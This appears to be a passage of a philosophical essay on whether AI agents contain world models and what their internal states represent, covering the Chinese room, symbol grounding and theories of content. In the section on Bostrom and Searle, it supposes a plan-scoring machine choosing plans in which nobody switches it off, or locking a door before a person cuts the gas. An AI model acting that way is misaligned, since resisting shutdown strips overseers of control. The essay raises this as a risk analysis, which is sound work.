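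Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then questioned them with a simplified set of either-or goals. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant that the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But the agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that one can recover an existing model from an agent's choices. It is not evidence that agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

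A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents whose goals must all be achieved in the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices place no bounds on the transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, and that doesn't determine how likely any action is to work. If all actions were equally good, its choices would be consistent with any transition probability from 0 to 1. This fits the thermostat, which relies on more heat raising the reading but not on how much or how reliably it does so.

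### What the theorem leaves open

The bound is loose for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 could be off by about 1.5 percentage points, so it may behave as if the event never happened. Instrument failures are rare events of this kind, so a controller could meet the theorem's conditions and still have no information about what happens when a tube freezes.

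Richens and colleagues also noted that the agents in their two theorems about models need different knowledge. An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment needs the transition probabilities, but these do not usually show which of two variables that change together causes the other. An agent that adapts to changed conditions needs to know which one is the cause. So a controller could fly to any airfield while its instruments work and still treat the altimeter needle and the aircraft's height as interchangeable.

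It is also unclear whether the agent "contains" the model in more than a bookkeeping sense. The authors said that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of choices, and that they had not shown that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything about its environment. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions, and with 50 attempts per goal there are about 100,000 either-or questions. A lookup table could list the right first action for each question and use another 400 entries to list how to get from each state to every other state. An agent using this table would handle all the either-or goals as well as possible. An outsider could calculate every transition probability from the table, but nothing in the table calculates them, much as nothing in Chen and colleagues' program LOOK-UP computes the law of falling bodies.

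This objection is much weaker if the agent must handle all goals, not only those in the proof. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) calculated how fast the number of goals grows. Even with at most two alternatives per goal, the same small environment has more than 10⁶⁶⁰ goals of depth 11. No table could hold them all, so an agent that can handle any of them presumably calculates its answers from something more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it depends on storage limits, which are not part of the theorem, and it applies only to agents that really are that general.

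### Readings as states

Even if an agent does calculate with transition probabilities, these describe transitions between the theorem's states, and the theorem places no restriction on what a state is. For example, each state could be an arrangement of needles on an instrument panel, and each goal a sequence of arrangements. The theorem applies if the present arrangement and the pilot's action always determine the odds of the next arrangement. A pilot who could produce any sequence of readings on request would then have a model of the readings, including how likely each needle is to move after each push on the controls, but he might not know that the readings are about a flight.

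In a real cockpit, though, the present readings do not determine the probabilities of the next ones. An altimeter may show 2,000 feet whether its air opening is clear or sealed by ice. If the pilot lowers the nose, the needle will fall if the opening is clear and stay put if it is sealed. Whether there is ice is a *hidden state*, which affects what happens next but is not revealed by any single reading. Richens and colleagues said they did not know what an agent would have to learn about hidden states to be as flexible as their theorem requires.

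The standard way to deal with a hidden state is to keep a probability for it and revise that probability after each reading. Suppose the opening is clear with probability *b* = 0.9, and that no ice forms or melts during the next few minutes. When the pilot lowers the nose, the needle falls 95% of the time if the opening is clear, and 5% of the time if it is sealed, because vibration can shake it. The pilot lowers the nose and the needle doesn't fall. The probability that the opening is clear drops to

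*b* = (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh (2001) showed how to replace *b*, which seems to go clearly beyond the readings because it is about ice, with a model that refers only to actions and readings. They defined a *test* as a sequence of actions together with the readings that might follow. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those readings if the controller takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* consists of the predictions for a few core tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for any other test. After each action and reading, the controller updates the core predictions and needs no other record of the past. They proved that a system with *k* hidden states never needs more than *k* core tests.

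In the altimeter example, one test is enough: lower the nose and see whether the needle falls. Its prediction is *p* = 0.05 + 0.9*b*, which is 0.86 at the start. If the needle stays put, the new prediction is

*p*_new = 0.05 + 0.05(*p* − 0.05)/(1 − *p*)

This gives 0.34, the same result as the calculation that uses ice. The formula contains only predictions about the needle. Two controllers with the same goals, one storing *p* and the other storing *b*, will always act alike, and anyone can convert one number into the other.

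### Whether the difference survives

This result blurs the line between a model of the readings and a model of the target. If a controller can predict its readings perfectly after any sequence of actions, its model of the readings already contains all the information about the target that the readings could supply. Whether the model therefore represents the target is a question for theories of content. The result also weakens the evidence from swapping instruments. A controller that keeps a compact set of predictions and one that tracks the hidden state must each learn how the new instrument's readings relate to the numbers it already keeps. Because the two sets of numbers are interchangeable, neither controller has an advantage.

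But readings do not always supply what matters. Suppose a room is at 20 °C on a 5-degree day, or at 16 °C on a 1-degree day with a lamp adding four degrees to the thermometer. People in the room would notice the difference at once, but the reading is 20 in both cases. The thermometer also responds the same way to any change in the heating, because the room loses heat at a rate that depends on the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, which is 15 degrees in both cases. No experiment with the valve and the thermometer could tell the two situations apart. A model with hidden states can still include both and give the lamp a probability of, say, 10%, though no reading will ever change that figure. A predictive state representation cannot represent the difference, since the two situations give the same predictions for every test.

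A controller needs this difference only if its goals are about the room. Cifuentes extended the 2025 theorem to agents that do not see the current state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided *δ* is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves at least half of the best possible result while revealing nothing. His theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action an agent that sees nothing can act at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. Its only real decision is the first one, between "at most *k*" successes and "more than *k*". To make it well, the agent needs the true probabilities of transitions that it never observes. Cifuentes pointed out that such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, and warned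 that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

The theorem does not cover how the agent gets these probabilities. The agent cannot learn them from readings that never vary, so either a designer must have supplied them or some other signal, such as a score from a person who could see the states, must have shaped its choices during training. Cifuentes noted that the requirement disappears if the goals are about the agent's observations instead. An agent can then be optimal without any information about the world behind them. He left open how much its choices would reveal about that world when the observations do vary. In the room with the lamp, a controller whose goal is a reading of 20 needs no further information. If its goal is a room at 20 degrees, it needs information about the lamp that its thermometer doesn't provide.

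## Thought experiments about operators who do not know what their signals mean

The theorems on successful agents leave open whether anything inside a controller means something to the controller itself. Philosophers have often approached this question by imagining a person in the controller's place, who receives its signals and produces its responses, and asking what he knows about the things the signals come from. Maturana's pilot is one such operator, and the best known is the person who works with Chinese writing in Searle's Chinese room.

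### A man with a rule book

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burned and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but such a program can answer that he didn't because it has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that a program like this literally understands the story.

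John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the claim by imagining that he ran the program himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are a restaurant script, a story and some questions about it, or that the symbols he returns are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English equally well.

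Searle understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones, even though he does everything the program does with the Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing more than he has. He concluded that running a program is never enough for *intentionality*, the way beliefs and desires are about something. He thought brains produce intentionality through their biology, and left open whether other materials could do the same.

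The *systems reply* is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply would say that his head now holds two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objected that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding was that it gave the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute.

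In another reply, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and imagined a man opening and closing the valves. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated pilot with access to real controls can land a real plane. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like calculation in this respect.

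### Cameras and motors

In the original story, people give the man symbols and he gives symbols back. In the *robot reply*, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so it does something very much like seeing, walking and hammering nails. This is meant to connect the symbols causally to the things they apply to, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains.

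Searle noted that this reply concedes that understanding is not just a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and follows his rules as before. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

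This version is the closest to a machine that steers by its sensors, and Searle's argument is weaker here. Suppose one squiggle arrives whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, and the rules then lead him to send out the squiggle that makes the arm reach for it. The incoming squiggle indicates hamburgers whether or not he knows it. The connection runs through the camera and the arm, which he can't memorise, so he can no longer say that everything in the system is also in him. He can report only on the part of the robot he has replaced.

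Searle could answer that such connections are too trivial to matter. A photoelectric cell connects an automatic door to the people who approach it, and he thought that the door understands nothing. He also rejected the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that thermostats can have beliefs, arguing that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs can't explain what is special about minds. But Searle's argument was about understanding and belief, which require more than representation does. One can agree with him about doors and thermostats and still think, as Bechtel did of Watt's governor, that a device can represent something without having beliefs.

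### A dictionary with only words in it

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the *symbol grounding problem* with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word they look up leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, one that is not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his problem is narrower than Searle's argument, because it concerned only AI systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle also had neural networks in mind. Harnad also thought that the problem could be solved.

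*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution, which relies on two kinds of non-symbolic representation. An *iconic* representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, such as the pattern a horse casts on the retina. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things, which lets the system identify a horse. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categorical representations, which would connect basic words to their objects. Other words could then be learned from combinations of these basic words. In his example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn to recognise a zebra from the description "striped horse", without having seen one.

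*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, investigated which words need this kind of start. It treats a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. If the dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", a reader must learn one of them elsewhere. A reader who already knows at least one word in every such circle can learn all the others from definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found that the smallest set of words meeting this condition makes up about 1% of a dictionary. So fairly little contact with the world might support a large vocabulary, at least in a reader who already knows how to use a definition.

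Searle had said that a camera would only give him more Chinese symbols. Harnad (2025) answers in *Language writ large* that Searle's method doesn't work on a robot. A computation is the same whatever carries it out, so Searle can take over a text-only program and report that he understands nothing. But sensing and moving are physical processes, and he can't become the whole robot by following its program. Harnad therefore distinguishes a machine that only converses like a person from one that also acts like a person in the world, and holds that the second machine's words would be grounded in what it can do. He doesn't claim that this would be enough for understanding, which he thinks also includes what it feels like to understand.

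In the same article, Harnad says that ChatGPT doesn't understand, because nothing connects its words directly to their referents. He also admits that nobody can explain how it does so much without that connection, and suggests that regularities in language may help when a model learns from enough text. In *Doing and Feeling*, a collection of his dialogues with chatbots, he shows Anthropic's Claude a drawing of two triangles and asks for one of the angles. Claude answers 50 degrees, later 25, and reaches the right answer of 155 only after Harnad corrects it many times, always in words. Harnad felt as if he were describing geometry to a blind person, but blind people can do geometry. Part of the trouble was that Claude misread the drawing, overlooking the marks that showed two sides were equal.

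### Unlabelled lights and buttons

Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a physical thing can get knowledge of the world from perception and use it to act successfully. He had already illustrated the difficulty in *Current Issues in the Philosophy of Mind* (1978) with a thought experiment in which you are in a windowless room with lights on two walls and buttons on the other two. According to a note, this is the control room of a giant robot, and you will live only if you find the robot food and shelter and keep it out of danger. The lights carry all the information you need, but neither the lights nor the buttons are labelled. A light in the corner might mean that something is attacking, or that a joint needs oil. If it goes out when you press a button, you may have killed the attacker, or the robot may just have looked away.

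Dennett thought that without labels you could survive only by luck. Labels would help only because you can read and already know what an attacker is. A brain has no such reader inside it. A label on a nerve would be another signal to interpret, and a tiny reader in the head would need a brain of his own. Since brains do interpret signals, Dennett concluded that they can't do it by translating them into a language that some inner part already understands. A brain has interpreted a signal correctly when the signal is in a position to guide what the whole animal does.

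The task in Dennett's room may be less hopeless than he thought. David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers gave a learning program much the same task in *Map learning with uninterpreted sensors and effectors* (1997). The program controlled a simulated robot by sending and receiving numbers, without being told what any of them stood for. Neighbouring distance sensors usually give similar readings, so the program could work out how the sensors were arranged by comparing its inputs. It then found out which outputs turned the robot or moved it forward, learned to follow paths, and built a map of the robot's surroundings.

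The program had some help, because its designers assumed that small movements usually change the readings gradually. It also could not have found out whether its map was mirror-reversed, because a map and its mirror image predict the same distances and the robot would steer equally well by either. An operator in Dennett's room could learn how the lights change with the buttons and still not know which light means food. To learn that, he would need to see some consequence, such as every light going dim when one of them stays off for a day, and he might die while experimenting. Animals avoid much of this risk because evolution has already connected many of their signals to suitable responses.

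Dennett later used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what evolution and computers have in common. One of his examples in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) is the lift, whose human operators followed rules about loads and stops until programs replaced them. The programmers named parts of the code and added comments to help human readers, but the finished program runs without these labels. Dennett thought that comprehension is built up from competences like these and comes in degrees, whereas Searle wrote that a computer doesn't understand even partially.

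A system that performs a task without understanding it may still represent what the task involves. A lift's controller, for example, may store the number of the lift's current floor and use it to decide which way to move the lift. If a sensor misses a floor, the stored number is wrong and the lift stops in the wrong place. The stored number therefore represents the lift's position, although nobody would say that the lift knows what a floor is.

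### An octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an operator that learns without a rule book. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything the messages are about. One day it cuts B off and starts answering in B's place. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. Later a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to say, and they concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

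Searle stipulated perfect answers, so no machine's performance could count against him. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would eventually fail, which makes their claim easier to test. They reported that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gave incoherent advice about fending off a bear and got simple sums wrong, and they argued that no model trained only on text could do such sums. The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried their prompts on its successor, GPT-3. GPT-3 got the sums right and, after he adjusted the prompt, gave reasonable advice about bears.

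The language researcher Julian Michael argued in *To Dissect an Octopus* that this missed the point of the bear example, which was meant to illustrate how B deals with a new situation. A model can repeat the National Park Service's advice without being able to deal with new situations. This is a fair defence of the bear example, but the claim about arithmetic was a prediction, and it was wrong. Michael also thought that GPT-2's mistakes were poor evidence for Bender and Koller, because its training rewarded likely continuations of web text. It might therefore produce a wrong answer even if it could work out the right one.

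A large body of text also reveals a lot about the world, which the story makes easy to forget. People write what they do partly because of what bears and coconuts are like, so their messages are indicators of these things. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) compared the contexts in which newspapers mention the 50 largest US cities. Neighbouring cities tend to appear in similar contexts, and these similarities alone were enough to place the cities on a map whose coordinates correlated with the real ones. An octopus with enough messages might similarly learn that bears are much stronger than people and that thin sticks break, even if it could not recognise a bear.

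*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill and colleagues, examines what a learner can in principle work out from text if it can find out only whether two expressions are equal in a given context, as when a line of code checks that *x* equals 3. If each expression always has the same value, the learner can list all expressions in a fixed order and represent each by the first one on the list that equals it. If the list starts with single digits, "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" both become "4". Two expressions then get the same representation exactly when they have the same meaning. But the paper proves that if an expression's value can change with its context, there are languages for which no program can do this. Even where the method works, the learner knows only which expressions are equivalent and has learned nothing that connects "4" with four coconuts.

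Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on text alone, and many current models also learn from images. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* calls text-only models completely ungrounded. But it treats understanding as a matter of degree, and assumes that models trained on other inputs as well have a shallow form of it.

### From the operator to the system

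An operator's failure to understand signals does not by itself show that the whole system represents nothing by them. A person can understand Chinese even though none of their neurons does. Searle's argument depends on an inference from the man to the whole system, and people often make a similar inference about the other cases. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), by Vincent Müller, therefore reads Searle as setting the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

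Searle argued that if the man memorised the whole system, it would be only a part of him and so couldn't understand anything he didn't. But parts of a person can represent things differently from the person. If you spin on an office chair for half a minute and stop suddenly, fluid in your inner ear keeps moving. Your balance organs signal that you are turning, and your eyes move to compensate, although you know that you are sitting still. Part of your nervous system represents a rotation that you don't believe is happening. In the same way, a man who had memorised a program might contain a state that stood for hamburgers without knowing that it did.

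The man's ignorance is also compatible with very different programs. Suppose one rule book for the man inside the robot is an enormous table listing a motor symbol for every possible series of camera symbols. With another, he keeps a mark on squared paper, moves it after each motor symbol he sends, and corrects its position when the camera symbols don't fit. Lines on the paper correspond to walls, and he checks them before choosing a motor symbol. With either book, he would say he has no idea what he is doing. But the squared paper works as a map of the robot's surroundings, and if the robot's feet slip, the mark will be in the wrong place until he corrects it. One would therefore have to read the rule book, rather than ask the man, to find out whether the system has a model.

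Searle could reply that the paper is a map only to someone who interprets it as one. He made a similar point about his stomach, which an observer could also describe as processing information. Answering this serious objection requires a theory of how any state can be about something, but the objection does not depend on what the man in the room knows.

Our reaction to the story may also be unreliable. Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* for such stories in his 1980 reply to Searle. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* explains that he recommended "turning the knobs" of a story, or changing its details to see whether the intuition survives. One could change the speed, for example. A language model typically needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or adjustable number, for each short piece of text it produces. At one operation per second, a man working through a model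 with ten billion parameters would need more than 600 years for each piece. Our intuitions about someone shuffling slips of paper may not be a good guide to a process of this size. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute Searle, who could still insist that size makes no difference.

If Searle's intuition is right, a system could give perfect answers without understanding them, and neither the right answers nor the right program would guarantee understanding. This would be an important result about the concept of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's wider target as functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states. Searle invented his room, so he could decide what was in it, but nobody writes the rule book of a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs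 improve, and the result might work more like the table or more like the map. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that the debate should therefore focus on empirical study of the representations behind a model's behaviour.

### Machines without beliefs or desires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might cause human extinction while pursuing their goals. Searle reviewed the book that year in the *New York Review of Books*, in *What Your Computer Can't Know*. He argued that a chess computer doesn't know it is playing chess, and that computers in general have no beliefs, desires or motives, so they would never set out on their own to destroy us. He granted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight.

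Such robots would kill people without any desires, so Searle must have thought that the danger depends on a person who wants the harm. But machines often do things that nobody wants. For example, an autopilot with a blocked pitot tube can stall a plane. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark remarked that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would hardly be reassured by the claim that machines can't have goals.

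Bostrom's argument requires goals only in this modest sense. He defined superintelligence by cognitive performance and left open whether it would be conscious. Suppose a program scores plans by how well it predicts they would achieve some result, then carries out the plan with the highest score. If it predicts that the result is less likely once it has been switched off, it will tend to choose plans in which nobody switches it off, without needing to fear death.

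The Chinese room gives no reason to expect harmless behaviour, because Searle stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone outside asks how to treat a snakebite and follows the answer, her survival depends on what is written, not on whether the man understood it. The claim that machines without real desires will never pursue an aim persistently enough to be dangerous is a prediction about behaviour, and one would have to test it on actual machines.

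Whether a machine has a model affects what harm it can do. A boiler with a jammed thermostat may burst, but it won't do anything to stop a person from turning off the gas. A machine that could predict the person's actions might lock the door first. A model of its camera images could be enough for this, if images of a hand on the valve had regularly come before images of a cold boiler. The machine wouldn't need beliefs in Searle's sense, and might not need a model of people.

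## What makes a signal or an internal state about the world

One objection is that a state, like a map, is about something only if someone interprets it, so nothing inside a controller could be about anything on its own. Answering this requires an account of how a state can be about something without an interpreter. Philosophers have proposed several, but all of them have trouble explaining which of a state's causes it is about. For example, an altimeter needle moves because a sealed capsule in the instrument expands. The capsule expands because the outside air pressure falls, and the pressure falls because the plane climbs. If a pilot forms an internal state in response to the needle, then the needle, capsule, pressure and height have all helped to cause it, and as long as the instrument works, the state varies with all four. The difficulty of explaining why the state is about the height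 and not the needle is called the *distance problem*, because the candidates lie at different distances along the causal chain.

### A bacterium and a stock report

Some bacteria that live in water and mud contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals. The Earth's magnetic field turns the chain, and the cell with it, like a compass needle, so the bacterium swims along the field line. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down into the mud, away from the harmful oxygen in the surface water. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. A northern bacterium moved south of the equator swims up towards the oxygen.

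Whether that bacterium has made a mistake depends on what its magnets represent. If they represent the direction of magnetic north, they are right even as the cell swims to its death, but if they represent the direction of water low in oxygen, they are wrong.

The same problem can arise for an AI agent. Suppose one built on a language model runs a drinks machine in an office. Every morning it receives a stock report, which subtracts recorded sales from recorded deliveries. Today the report lists "cola: 4", and the agent orders more because the number is below six. But overnight somebody reached in and took three cans, so only one is left. Let F be the agent's internal state after it reads the report. F is correct if it is about the figure in the report, but false if it is about the cans.

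### What the state indicates

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the way tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Roughly, a state indicates a fact if, in the circumstances, the state would not occur unless the fact were true. The problem is that indication in this sense can't be wrong. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a frog. If flies usually set off a certain state in the frog's brain and bees occasionally do too, then on a purely causal theory the state means "fly or bee", so the frog makes no error when it snaps at a bee.

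Dretske's remedy was to appeal to function. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank, and it keeps that function when it jams. But in *Misrepresentation* (1986) he admitted that function doesn't settle the case of the magnetic bacterium. We can equally well describe its magnets' function as indicating low-oxygen water or as indicating the direction of the magnetic field. Indicating the field's direction is enough for survival where the bacterium normally lives. On the second description, the transplanted cell's magnets work perfectly and the cell is just in the wrong place. Dretske concluded that a creature this simple has no definite capacity to misrepresent anything.

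He thought that an animal with several routes to the same fact is better off. Suppose it can detect a predator by smell, sound or sight, and can learn new signs of one. No single signal then accompanies its internal state, and one cannot list the signals and say that the state means "this smell or that sound", because learning keeps changing the list. What stays constant is the predator. (Many real magnetic bacteria do sense oxygen as well, so they have a second route. Philosophers usually discuss a simplified version.)

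On this view, an agent that can reach F only through the stock report is in the same position as the simplified bacterium. If an agent can also reach F through a technician's email, a photograph of the shelf or a customer's complaint, and can learn to use a new sensor, its state corresponds more closely to the cans than to any one reading. The same reasoning favours the pilot who only has to learn a new dial when someone replaces his altimeter. The reasoning is somewhat weaker for an agent that receives only text, because every email or report, however it is worded, contains somebody's claim about the cans. The agent's state could still be about what people claim about the stock rather than the stock itself.

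### What the user of the state needs

Ruth Millikan's theory, set out briefly in *Biosemantics* (1989), explains a signal's content by its *consumer*, the mechanism that uses the signal, rather than by its causes. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why the consumer exists. In the bacterium, the consumer is the machinery that propels the cell. This machinery helped the cell's ancestors by taking them to water low in oxygen, not by taking them north. So the magnets represent the direction of low-oxygen water, and in the southern hemisphere they misrepresent it.

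Millikan doesn't require a signal to be reliable. A beaver slaps the water with its tail at the slightest sign of danger, and the other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but the habit survives because of the few that are not, so the slap means danger.

Other philosophers accept that selection fixes content but disagree with Millikan about the bacterium. Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) ties the content of a sensory state to what the sensory system has the function of *responding to*. The magnets respond to the magnetic field and not to oxygen, so on her approach they represent the field, and the transplanted cell is not mistaken. Millikan's account also may not distinguish contents finely enough. The bacterium's ancestors needed water that was low in oxygen, free of poison and not too hot, and it is not obvious why the magnets should represent only the low oxygen.

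On Millikan's account, what F represents depends on how the agent was trained. If developers kept adjusting the agent until its orders left real customers with enough cola, the part that turns F into an order exists because of cases in which there really were about four cans, so F represents four cans. If they instead trained it in a simulation that contained only reports, and rewarded it for keeping the reported figure between 6 and 30, cans don't explain why its orders earned a reward. F then represents the reported figure, and the theft has not made F false.

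The two controllers described earlier always act alike, although one stores a probability that the altimeter's air opening is clear and the other stores only a prediction about the needle. For Millikan, the formula that updates the number doesn't settle what the number is about. Both numbers can represent the state of the opening if the controllers have their design because it led to safe landings, but both are about the needle if training selected the controllers only for predicting it.

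### What would make the action succeed

*Success semantics* also explains content by use, but without appealing to history. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that if we count a chicken's avoidance of a kind of caterpillar as a belief that such caterpillars are poisonous, then the belief is true if the avoidance is useful. J. T. Whyte's *Success Semantics* (1990) develops this into the view that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief causes will satisfy the desires behind them.

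Applying the theory requires knowing what the desires are. If the bacterium's goal is to reach low-oxygen water, its magnets are right when such water lies ahead, but if its goal is to swim north, they are right whenever they point north. The bacterium does only one thing, so nothing else in its behaviour indicates which goal it has.

The agent does more, because F makes it order cans, tell a customer that six colas are not available, and lower the price of lemonade to spread demand. The success of all these actions depends on there being four cans, while the other conditions they depend on, such as a supplier who delivers, vary from one action to the next. So success semantics has a much stronger basis for assigning content to a state when an agent uses that state in many ways. But if all the agent's goals concern the reported figure, the condition its actions share is that the report has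 a 4 in it. This agrees with the result for optimal agents, whose goals determine whether they need information about anything behind their observations.

Dennett's account also doesn't depend on a system's history. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he held that a system has beliefs if one can reliably predict much of what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Treating the bacterium this way adds nothing, because "it swims along the field line" already predicts every movement, including the fatal one. Dennett would not have looked for a deeper fact about whether the magnets mean north or safety. He illustrated the point with another drinks machine, which accepts American quarters and mistakenly enters the same state when someone inserts a metal slug of the right size and weight. Its owner then moves it to Panama, where people use it to sell drinks for quarter-balboa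 coins of the same size and weight. The state is now correct for a quarter-balboa and mistaken for a quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Interpretation works better on the agent because there is more behaviour to predict. If a photograph of a nearly empty shelf makes it revise its order and ask who took the cans, we predict it best by supposing it had a false belief about cans. If it ignores the photograph and keeps ordering by the report, we predict it better by treating it as concerned with the figure. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in 2025, as Millière and Buckner report. They think that because we constantly and literally describe language models as answering questions, and answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, we are justified in attributing those too. Our habits of description seem too generous to justify that inference, since people also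 describe a lift as wanting to close its doors.

The theories disagree about the lost bacterium mainly because they focus on different parts of the causal chain. Neander considers what drives the sensor and finds no error, while Millikan considers what the swimming was for and finds one. Dretske and Dennett think the bacterium is too simple for a definite answer, and success semantics gives no answer until a goal is specified. The theories disagree less about the agent if it has several sources of information, many uses for F and a training history in which real cans mattered. Without those, the agent's case is much like the bacterium's, despite the agent's larger vocabulary.

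### Structure, and Newman's objection

In another kind of theory, what internal states represent depends partly on how they relate to one another. A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances between streets. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), added that the system must use the correspondence. His main example is the rat's place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, even when the rat is at rest, so a rat could run through two routes internally and choose the shorter one before moving.

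The bacterium has nothing like this. The angle of its magnets mirrors the angle of the field, but the cell never compares one angle with another. Shea's theory also covers states that merely correlate with something, provided the correlation explains how the system does what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. On that basis the magnets probably represent the direction of low-oxygen water, as Millikan holds. The agent may well have a structure it can use. If its states for 3, 4 and 5 lie in order, and it moves along them to work out what will be left after two sales, the order mirrors both quantities of cans and the figures in tomorrow's report.

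The mathematician Max Newman raised a more drastic problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Suppose you have three sensations, each less bright than the one before. On Russell's view, you can infer that there are three things outside you and that some relation orders them in the same way, but you can't know what the things are or what the relation is.

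Newman replied that this is hardly any knowledge at all. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so the pairs (teapot, Moon), (Moon, left shoe) and (teapot, left shoe) make up a relation with the required pattern. Any three things can be paired in this way, but two are not enough. Russell's inference therefore tells you only that the world contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, and said that he had been assuming more than structure all along, because he had also assumed that our perceptions are continuous with the physical world in space and time.

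A network's internal states face the same objection. Suppose that its states for "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie along a line. They match three temperatures, but also three cities by latitude and three books by thickness. Researchers have found such matches between language models' states and colours or places, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains why a match alone can't establish what the states are about. (Words like "and" and "or" may be exceptions, since their role in reasoning could be all there is to their meaning.)

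The usual reply is that a state's causes and uses narrow down what it could stand for. If we know only that the three states stand for three temperatures, there are six ways to pair them. If texts about frost cause the first state, and the first state leads to advice about coats, that fixes one pairing and leaves two ways to pair the others. A second link of this kind leaves only one.

This reply rules out teapots and shoes, but not the nearer links of a causal chain. The number of cans on the shelf, the difference between recorded deliveries and recorded sales, and the figure in the report normally rise and fall together, and all three help to cause the agent's states, so neither structure nor causation can settle which of them the states are about. The remaining criterion is use, in particular which of the three the agent's success has depended on.

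### Whether a language model's words refer

The agent also writes messages, such as "We are nearly out of cola." Its words could refer to cola even if nothing inside it does, because words have a history of public use. *Externalism* about reference is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

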